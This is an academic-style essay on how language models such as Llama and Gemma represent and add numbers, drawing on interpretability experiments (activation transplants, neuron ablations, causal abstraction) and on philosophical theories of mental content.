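The weekday transplants are weaker evidence than the month transplants because the researchers chose how to number the days after seeing the results. With Monday counted as 1, states from weekday questions produced numbers 4 higher than expected, so the researchers counted Monday as 5 when they moved sums in the other direction. In a different experiment, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They admit that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

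### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues looked in layer 18 for those whose output lay largely within the subspace for the sum. They found 28, or 0.2% of the neurons in the layer. They switched these off, and in a separate test switched off all the others in the layer instead.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Guessing |
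|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| 1–12 months later | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| 13–24 months later | 65% | 24% | 71% | 8% |
| 1–7 days later | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| 1–24 hours later | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The other layers were intact throughout, so the 28 neurons don't add on their own. They depend on earlier layers to bring the two numbers to the right position and on later layers to produce the answer. Within layer 18, though, they perform most of the computation that these questions need. Removing the roughly 14,000 others improved accuracy on the longer stretches of months.

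The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers but not a 12-month year. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with period 5 each push the state on a five-position circle, and their combined push points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The other groups do the same on their own circles. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, Llama gave more probability to answers that were off by one.

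This supplies much of a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, in which a model turns the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum. The trigonometric method requires multiplication. Llama's neurons can multiply, unlike ordinary artificial neurons, because each one computes two weighted totals, passes one through a fixed curve and multiplies the result by the other. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons compute one total mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add.

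The account is still incomplete. The numbers 2 and 22 have the same position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the neurons with longer periods were almost inactive for "four hours after 18:00". Something else must lead Llama to answer 22:00 rather than 02:00. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 neurons worked worst when both numbers in a sum were large.

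### What "the state stands for 14" predicts

Someone with a complete list of Llama's activations for "six months after August" could see which values occurred in layer 18, but she couldn't tell from the list alone that the same state would produce "14" in an addition problem. If she knew that the state stood for 14, she could predict this, and also that "five months after September" would lead to a similar state and "five months after October" to a different one. As with Dennett's two boxes, we can easily state what the cases have in common by saying what they are about.

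However, a defender of mechanism alone can give more than a list. She can define a type of state by its causes and effects. Both "6 + 8 =" and "six months after August" produce it, and it leads to "14" in one setting and "February" in the other. This is the kind of common state that Stich needed. To cover new questions, she can measure the angle of each numeral and month on each circle, and say that the angles of the state in layer 18 are the sums of the inputs' angles. The numbers in this description only measure angles. The description predicts the results of the transplants as well as "the state stands for 14" does, and it explains them better, because it shows how the neurons produce the state.

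Llama's mistake about October is harder for her to describe. She can report that Llama's state after "twenty months after October" had the same angles as its state after "10 + 20 =", and that the former then led to a month other than June. But to say that the earlier step was right and the later one wrong, she would have to know what the question asked. The adder with a bad gate raises the same difficulty, but here it matters in practice, because an engineer who wanted to improve Llama's answers would need to know which step to repair.

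The labels are also less arbitrary than in the small modular network, where 112 relabellings preserved every sum. The state from the months question leads to the token "14", which also appears in prices, ages and dates in Llama's training texts. Anyone who interprets the state as some other number must also reinterpret all of those uses.

Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that a state represents something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information for the task, and the state can be wrong. The sum in layer 18 clearly meets the first two. Whether it can be wrong depends on which algorithm we compare it with. Suppose that, given "six months after August", Llama went into its state for 13 instead of 14 and answered January. We would naturally say that it had misrepresented the sum. But a more complicated algorithm that included this exception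 would match Llama exactly, and by that algorithm's standard the state would not be an error.

This is Kripke's quus problem again. Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring the simpler algorithm if it predicts more, or if the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. Lewis and Millikan relied on similar considerations, so causal abstraction still requires a choice between plus and quus, but it lets researchers apply that choice to a system's internal states as well as its answers.

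### Matching any network to any algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, warns researchers against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's workings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the theory itself doesn't exclude such stories. If researchers may use any reversible rule to translate a network's states, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

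- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm its own place and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers.

By the second condition, each state identifies the input that produced it. A translation rule of unlimited complexity can therefore label each state with what the algorithm would have computed for that input. When a researcher transplants a label, the rule has to convert the labels back into activations. By the third condition, some state leads to the answer that the algorithm requires, so the rule can map the labels to such a state. The network that adds *x* and *y* first could therefore pass every test for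 adding *y* and *z* first. Cummins would call this cheating. The argument resembles the one about Putnam's rock but is stronger, because here the interventions work too.

Because of the last condition, the theorem applies only to networks that already give the right sums. It implies that transplants with unlimited translation rules can't show *how* those networks add.

In one experiment, a language model had to name the recipient at the end of a sentence about one person giving something to another. Sutter and colleagues trained a small reversible network as the translation rule and got perfect agreement between the proposed algorithm and language models whose weights were still random. They also found an alignment for two small trained models that had never learned the task, so the translation rule must have supplied the ability these models lacked.

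Another experiment is especially damaging because the researchers knew which algorithm the networks had been trained to follow. The statements "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" are true in the same cases but can be evaluated in different steps. The researchers trained networks to follow the steps of the first, using a method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) that builds transplants into training. When they limited the translation to a rotation, transplants in the second layer agreed perfectly with the first algorithm but only about 75% of the time with the second. With the more flexible translation, this difference almost disappeared.

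### Simple maps and new cases

The obvious reply is to allow only simple translation rules, such as rotations. There is some independent reason to do so, because neurons in the next layer start by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so they can easily use information that lies along a fixed direction. In the experiment with sentences, simple rules worked nearly perfectly only for the fully trained model, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues found this result appealing but said that they couldn't turn the intuition into an argument.

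A limit on complexity can also exclude true explanations. Some small networks store sequences of symbols in ways no rotation can separate, though Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. The limit doesn't exclude every false explanation either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps find spurious features, which combine causally unrelated features to behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In a grammar test, such a map could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

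The better reply is to test the match on cases that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues repeated the sentence experiment, training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. The alignment failed for the random model, but for the trained model the flexible map still worked perfectly and the simple one fairly well. This suggests that the map had memorized facts about particular names in the random model, but had found something the trained model used.

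Feucht and colleagues have good evidence of this kind. They used rotations to search for the subspaces, separately for each type of question, with at most 16 directions out of 4,096. In the months task, they rewarded the search only for getting the right month. Nothing in that reward favored states that would produce "14" after an equals sign, or that would distinguish a March that came from 3 from one that came from 15. The neuron tests are also hard to explain as products of the map. The researchers used the subspace to choose the 28 neurons, but switching a neuron off involves no translation, and it also harmed answers to reworded questions.

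Geiger and colleagues distinguish between implementing an algorithm and behaving in a way that the algorithm explains. Their example is a circuit that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The expected algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Their circuit compares the first pair, but works out the final answer directly from all four objects and never stores a result for the second pair. Since an observer can recover the missing result from the first result and the final answer, a translation exists under which the circuit implements the expected algorithm. They are inclined to accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, because an engineer can still use the translation to control the circuit.

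They don't think it follows that the algorithm is a good explanation of what the circuit does. People usually want to know how a system will behave on inputs they haven't tried, or after more training. If a child sorts pairs of shapes and faces by comparing within each pair first, we expect her to sort pairs of arrows too, once she can tell up from down. An algorithm supports such a prediction only if new inputs reach the same internal states, which depends on how the system works and learns.

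This division is sensible, but if almost any network that gives correct sums implements every algorithm for addition, learning that Llama implements a particular one tells us almost nothing about Llama. The useful claim is that the way Llama computes a sum predicts the results of new transplants and explains its errors. Feucht and colleagues tested that claim directly.

### Several explanations that fit

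More than one explanation may pass even a demanding test, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several ways to align the same network with the same algorithm. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), perfect agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds the statistical worry that the more complicated the explanations researchers consider, the more likely they are to find a false one that fits.

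*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) compares the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in terms of different underlying quantities and still get identical predictions. Its evidence comes from very small networks, so the problem may be less serious in large ones, though that would need to be shown. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats underdetermination as a normal feature of reasoning from limited evidence. It describes one response, constructive empiricism, on which a researcher can use a feature to predict and control a model without believing that the feature is one of the model's real concepts. Egan's view of content as a gloss has a similar appeal.

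This caution seems right about some claims about Llama and excessive about others. There may be no further answer to whether the state "really" stands for 14 or for a set of angles that match those of 14. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do, and most people already have the concept of 14. But any acceptable explanation would have to include the findings that these 28 neurons matter for adding and that Llama often has the right sum when it names the wrong month.

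In November, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field has good tools for looking inside networks but no shared rules for what to conclude from the results. They want researchers to treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis, and to separate several claims that are easily confused. Information may be present in a network without being used. A part may affect behaviour without doing the job that researchers assign to it. Knowing each part's job does not show how the parts depend on one another.

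They use zebra finches to illustrate the difference between affecting a behaviour and being responsible for it. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits that didn't need the region in the long run. Experiments on neural networks can mislead in the opposite way, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a part that researchers have removed.

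The fall from 95% to 24% is open to the same doubt, since switching off 28 neurons might just disturb later layers. Transplants are more informative because each should produce a particular wrong answer, and a general disturbance is unlikely to turn the answer to an unrelated sum into 14. Feucht and colleagues traced the number of months to the last position at about layer 15 and the sum to layer 18. They didn't work out how later layers turn 14 into February, although many of Llama's mistakes seem to happen there. They also studied only one model, so nobody knows yet whether other models reuse ordinary addition for the calendar.

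## The same number in digits, words, code and images inside a language model

Llama reaches much the same state from "6 + 8 =" as from "six months after August", so that state isn't specific to one way of asking. People can also write eight as "8", "eight" or "VIII", or show it in a picture. If a language model had a separate state for each of these, the states would look like internal numerals. A single state for all of them would look more like a representation of the number, but it wouldn't be proof. A calculator with an extra key marked "eight" could convert input from either key to the binary numeral 1000, which is still a numeral.

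Models vary widely in how well they handle different notations. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested whether models could compare numbers written in different notations. Among open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the best got 70% right and the worst did no better than guessing. Two of them almost always chose the second number, whatever the values. GPT-4.1 got over 92% right. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested text embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of values for uses such as search. Most were slightly more accurate with "twenty-four" than with "24", but accuracy was low with both. We can't tell from these scores whether two notations produce the same internal state, because a model could have a shared state and use it badly.

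### Shared neurons in sums, code and word problems

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked inside three Llama 3 models. They posed each problem as a bare expression, as Python code and as a word problem. The models' accuracy depended heavily on the format. The smallest got 21% of 2,520 multiplications right as bare expressions, 48% as word problems and 73% as code.

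For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much the answer changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation from another problem. They then selected the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. In Llama 3 8B, the model kept nearly all of its ability to add and subtract when the researchers left a few hundred of these shared neurons per layer intact and set the other neurons in those layers to their average activations. Setting only the shared neurons to their averages severely damaged this ability, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

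To repair mistakes, the researchers also took problems that the model got right as code or word problems but wrong as bare expressions, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses one circuit for all the formats, and that this circuit is sometimes in the wrong state.

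The repairs are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the copied activations came from a run that got the right answer for the same two numbers and so probably contained that answer. The repairs show that Llama's last layers process these activations similarly in every format, but the original mistake could still have come from an earlier step that differs between formats.

The formats might also share neurons simply because the model answered every problem with a single token of digits. Neurons that help to write "52" would be useful after any question with that answer. When the researchers sorted the shared neurons by the rules they seemed to follow, nearly four-fifths of the labels for bare sums concerned the result and not the numbers being added. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons got the same labels in all three formats, and the average for the four operations was 31%.

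### A number held back for the next digit

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate a model's internal state for a number from its preparation for the next token. The researchers studied Gemma 4 12B, which accepts images as well as text and writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it problems such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, which both equal 52, as text and as pictures of the text.

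They used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions, out of 3,840, that controlled the answer in each of the four conditions. Swapping the state along these directions between two problems of the same kind made Gemma write the other problem's full answer in 69–86% of cases. Text and images had different directions. When the researchers used one medium's directions in the other, for the same operation, they got on average only 53% of the effect of the other medium's own directions. Rotating the changes and rescaling them by a single factor raised this to 91% on problems they hadn't used to fit the rotation. A random rotation didn't work. Strictly speaking, then, Gemma has several states for 52, but the differences between numbers form nearly the same pattern in each, like two maps of a town printed at different sizes and angles. Nobody has shown that Gemma itself performs the rotation.

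The researchers split the 22 directions into 9 that the model's final step uses to choose the next digit and 13 that don't directly affect that choice. The 13 still distinguished numbers. After aligning the four conditions, the researchers could use these directions to pick out a number they hadn't used for the alignment from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, compared with 38% for 13 random directions and 5% for guessing.

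To find out what the hidden directions do, they built mixed states. In one kind, the 9 directions came from a problem with an answer such as 52, and the 13 came from a problem with an answer such as 57. Gemma still output 5 first, and its top prediction for the second digit then matched the hidden number, here 7, in 77.6% of cases. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, gave similar results. The hidden directions therefore hold information about the answer beyond the next token.

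That information could still be about a numeral. Someone about to write "57" might be thinking of the quantity or just "first 5, then 7". When the researchers combined the 9 directions for a number like 52 with the 13 for one like 67, Gemma wrote 57 about half the time, which is what a stored second digit would produce. A better test would move the hidden state into a task that doesn't call for digits, such as saying whether a number is more than 60. The months study did something similar by moving sums into questions about the calendar. The images shown to Gemma contained printed digits, so they tested the same notation presented in a new way. The recordings from human neurons instead compared numerals with dots, and very few cells responded to both.

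### Unfamiliar symbols and different things to count

If a system adds numbers and doesn't just manipulate symbols, changing the symbols should affect its accuracy only by making the problem harder to read. In the tests for *Semantic Deception* (2025), each prompt contains a dictionary that pairs new symbols with the digits and operators, followed by an addition of three to five digits written in those symbols. The sums stay the same while the dictionary changes. The researchers expected models to do worse when the symbols had strong meanings of their own. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes a related test that replaces the numbers, the operators or both with arbitrary tokens and uses the drop in accuracy to measure how much a model depends on memory.

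Yan mentions earlier studies in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. Some researchers conclude that such models rely on surface patterns. Errors with unfamiliar symbols don't establish this, because the task requires translating as well as adding, and a child who can add would also make mistakes with a new set of digits. Researchers could test the translation alone, or look inside the model for the state that the ordinary digits produce. Exoo and colleagues found such a state in their small network, which treated a variable almost exactly like the number it stood for. Different answers to A + B and B + A are better evidence for surface patterns, since both sums use the same numerals.

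In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count the items in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis, keeping the task and format the same. No list contained duplicates or items that shouldn't be counted. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's most accurate and least accurate category.

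| Model | Ordinary list | Prompt names the separator | Tags around every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The gaps were above 25 points for every model when the lists in each category had the same number of tokens, so differences in length don't explain them. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these models only approximate a counting algorithm, since a real one wouldn't depend on what the items mean.

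The electronic adder treats six apples and six pounds alike, but only because someone has already turned them into numerals. A person counting a list has to find the items first, and may lose track more easily among chemical names than among cities. Trouble finding the items could explain DeepSeek's gap, which nearly disappeared when tags marked them, but not the gaps for o3 and Claude, which the tags didn't reduce. In those two models, counting evidently depended on what was in the list. All four models are more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

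### Patterns that a model may not use

The Fourier features in small networks and in Llama are very common. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from three families and found that they all represented numbers with the same main frequencies. Decoders they trained on sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking could usually read a number from a model's middle layers, and also worked on arithmetic problems. Decoders trained only on arithmetic worked much less well on ordinary sentences.

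Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, show why researchers should be careful about what they infer from such patterns. They looked for "spikes", unusually strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 as one goes through the numbers in order, and found them in every system they examined. Even simple lists of how often each number occurs in a body of text had them, although such lists can't add. The spikes in these lists presumably come from people's habits, such as a preference for round numbers.

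A stricter test checks whether a simple classifier can read a number's last digit from its embedding. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about the same size on the same text and scored them from 0 (no better than guessing) to 100 (perfect). A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored close to 0 even though it had a stronger spike at period 10 than the transformer.

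A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a system stores each number below 100 as the sum of its last digit and *B* times its tens digit. If *B* is 0.01, then 13 becomes 3.01, 23 becomes 3.02 and 14 becomes 4.01, so numbers with the same last digit sit close together. If *B* is 1, then 13, 22 and 31 all become 4, and their last digits can't be recovered from it. But the stored values of numbers ending in 4 are still, on average, exactly 1 higher than those of numbers ending in 3, so the spike at period 10 is as strong as before.

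The training data, the network's design, the training method and the way the text was split into tokens all affected whether the digits were readable. When the researchers moved numbers from one passage to another, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to how common it was, the score fell to about 0. The spikes remained in both cases, so the transformer must have learned the useful arrangement from the context in which numbers appear.

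Networks trained only on addition also varied in how they arranged numbers. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, the networks reliably learned to separate them by last digit. In that setup, every token of the answer has to wrap round at 1,000. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the arrangement depended on the training method and the random start. Networks trained in base 15 separated numbers by their remainders when divided by 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 showed no clean separation.

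So these structures depend heavily on notation. Fifteen is odd however you write it, but its last digit is 5 only in some bases. A state arranged by decimal digits reflects the decimal system, even if the model can reach that state from a word or a picture. It can still represent a number, just as a calculator's binary states can.

Fu and colleagues warn that a visible pattern doesn't guarantee that a model has organized numbers in a useful way. They criticize several studies for inferring too much from spikes, including the one by Nanda and colleagues. That criticism seems unfair to Nanda's study, which also removed frequencies from the network and measured the damage. But the warning applies to more than spikes, because even when numbers can be read from inside a model, the model may not add them. Barman and colleagues tested a small Llama model after extra training on arithmetic. Just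 before the model answered, a classifier could read the last digit of one number 87% of the time and of the other 98% of the time, but the last digit of their sum only 12.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

### What could make a state mean eight

Suppose a model does have one state for eight, and uses it. On a purely causal theory of content, a state means whatever reliably causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains Fodor's objection to such theories. A horse in bad light may trigger a person's state for dogs. If causes alone determine what the state means, it is hard to explain why it means "dog" and was triggered by mistake, rather than meaning "dog, or horse in bad light".

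Numbers raise a more basic difficulty, because the number eight doesn't cause anything. A token such as "8" or "eight" causes the model's state, so a purely causal theory suggests that the state means the token. Tracing the causes back to groups of eight things that led people to write "eight" doesn't fully solve this, because people also write about imaginary groups and about numbers far larger than any group they have counted. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that this loose connection between words and things is a serious obstacle for causal accounts of language models. Even when eight coins are present, they also have a weight and a value, and the causal link alone doesn't pick out their number. These problems apply to people as much as to models, which is a good reason to think that the theory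 is at fault.

Williams examines a different approach, in which states represent things partly by having a matching structure. Relations among the states must preserve relations among the things, as distances on a map preserve distances between towns. This approach suits numbers better than a causal theory does, especially if Benacerraf was right that a number is just a position in a structure. Gemma's states have some of this structure. Juan and colleagues found a single rotation that roughly takes the state for each number to the state for the next. They fitted it on additions in text, and it picked out the next number in 65–70% of new cases without any adjustment.

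However, matching structures are everywhere. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids. Williams therefore requires the system to put the correspondence to use, which involves two conditions:

- Later processing has to respond to the relations among the states. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives an example that fails this condition. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their shades might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades.
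- The system's success at its task has to depend on how good the match is. The frog fails this condition in the case of the asteroids, since they have nothing to do with how well it lives.

The 28 neurons in Llama do well on the first condition because they combine positions on circles into the position of the sum. The rotation in Gemma hasn't met it, because nobody has shown that the model uses the rotation to get from one number to the next.

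The second condition depends on what the task is, and Shea's answer resembles Millikan's. A system's task is to produce the outcomes that explain why its behaviour became established, whether through natural selection, learning from feedback or helping the system survive. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit lasted because those things were food, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

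Williams determines a language model's task from its training. The first stage rewards the model for predicting the next token. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be predicting text correctly. The likely next token can also give the wrong sum. After "In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Party says that 2 + 2 =", it is 5. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people rate their answers and mark down false ones because they are false. Williams argues that this gives a model the further task of getting facts right. On this view, the Llama models that Naganna and colleagues studied, which had only the first stage, have the task of predicting text, even when they add correctly.

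A model might still use the structure of numbers to predict text. Williams suggests testing this by moving a model's states closer to the real structure, and separately closer to the pattern of how people use the words, to see which helps more. The two should differ for numbers, since 100 probably appears in contexts more like those of 1,000 than those of 97. Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to such a test when they showed that a helix works with numbers in order but not with shuffled ones. But a shuffled order is a weak comparison, because it matches neither the structure of numbers nor the way people write about them.

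### What the mechanisms show about understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats understanding as seeing connections and distinguishes three kinds. In the most basic kind, one feature connects many presentations of the same thing. The paper's example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers strongly amplified this feature, Claude said that it was the bridge. The equivalent for numbers would be a single state for "8", "eight" and a picture of eight dots. The second kind connects features into facts about the world and keeps track of changes, as a small model did with the pieces on an Othello board. In the third kind, a general principle replaces a list of separate facts. The paper's main example of this is a network that learned addition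 modulo 113.

They present the three kinds as a hierarchy, but that network doesn't fit it very well. The network has only one token for each number, so it has no different presentations of a number to connect, and 112 relabellings leave open which number each token stands for. If it understands modular addition, it has the highest kind of understanding without the lowest. It would be more accurate to say that it has the structure of addition but not a concept of 37.

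Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptic who says that any good predictor will contain states that correlate with whatever produced its data, and that this correlation doesn't make the states about anything. They reply that the bridge feature affects what Claude writes, and that training can give a state a function, so that the state can be wrong. This is a good reply to the sceptic, but they admit that models combine principled mechanisms with shallow shortcuts, as in Claude's method for 36 + 59, and that the shortcuts sometimes prevail. They think people differ in trying to explain more with fewer principles. That may be true of scientists, though most adults remember the answers to simple sums.

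A more stubborn sceptic can accept all of these mechanisms and still say that the meaning in a model trained on text is only borrowed. Williams discusses a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about two people on separate islands who send each other telegraph messages. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. It can reply sensibly about coconuts but has no way to connect the word with coconuts.

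The octopus story is much less convincing for numbers. Although the octopus has never encountered a coconut, it has received eight signals in a row. It could count them, as Hauser said a calculator can count key presses, and find that five signals and three more make eight. A model that only reads text also receives real collections, including the lists in the counting study, though the models there counted some of them badly. The sceptic can reply that counting signals and continuing "5 + 3 =" are separate abilities, and that nothing yet connects them. Researchers could test this by taking the state a model reaches after counting eight items, copying it into an unrelated sum, and checking whether the model then answers 8.
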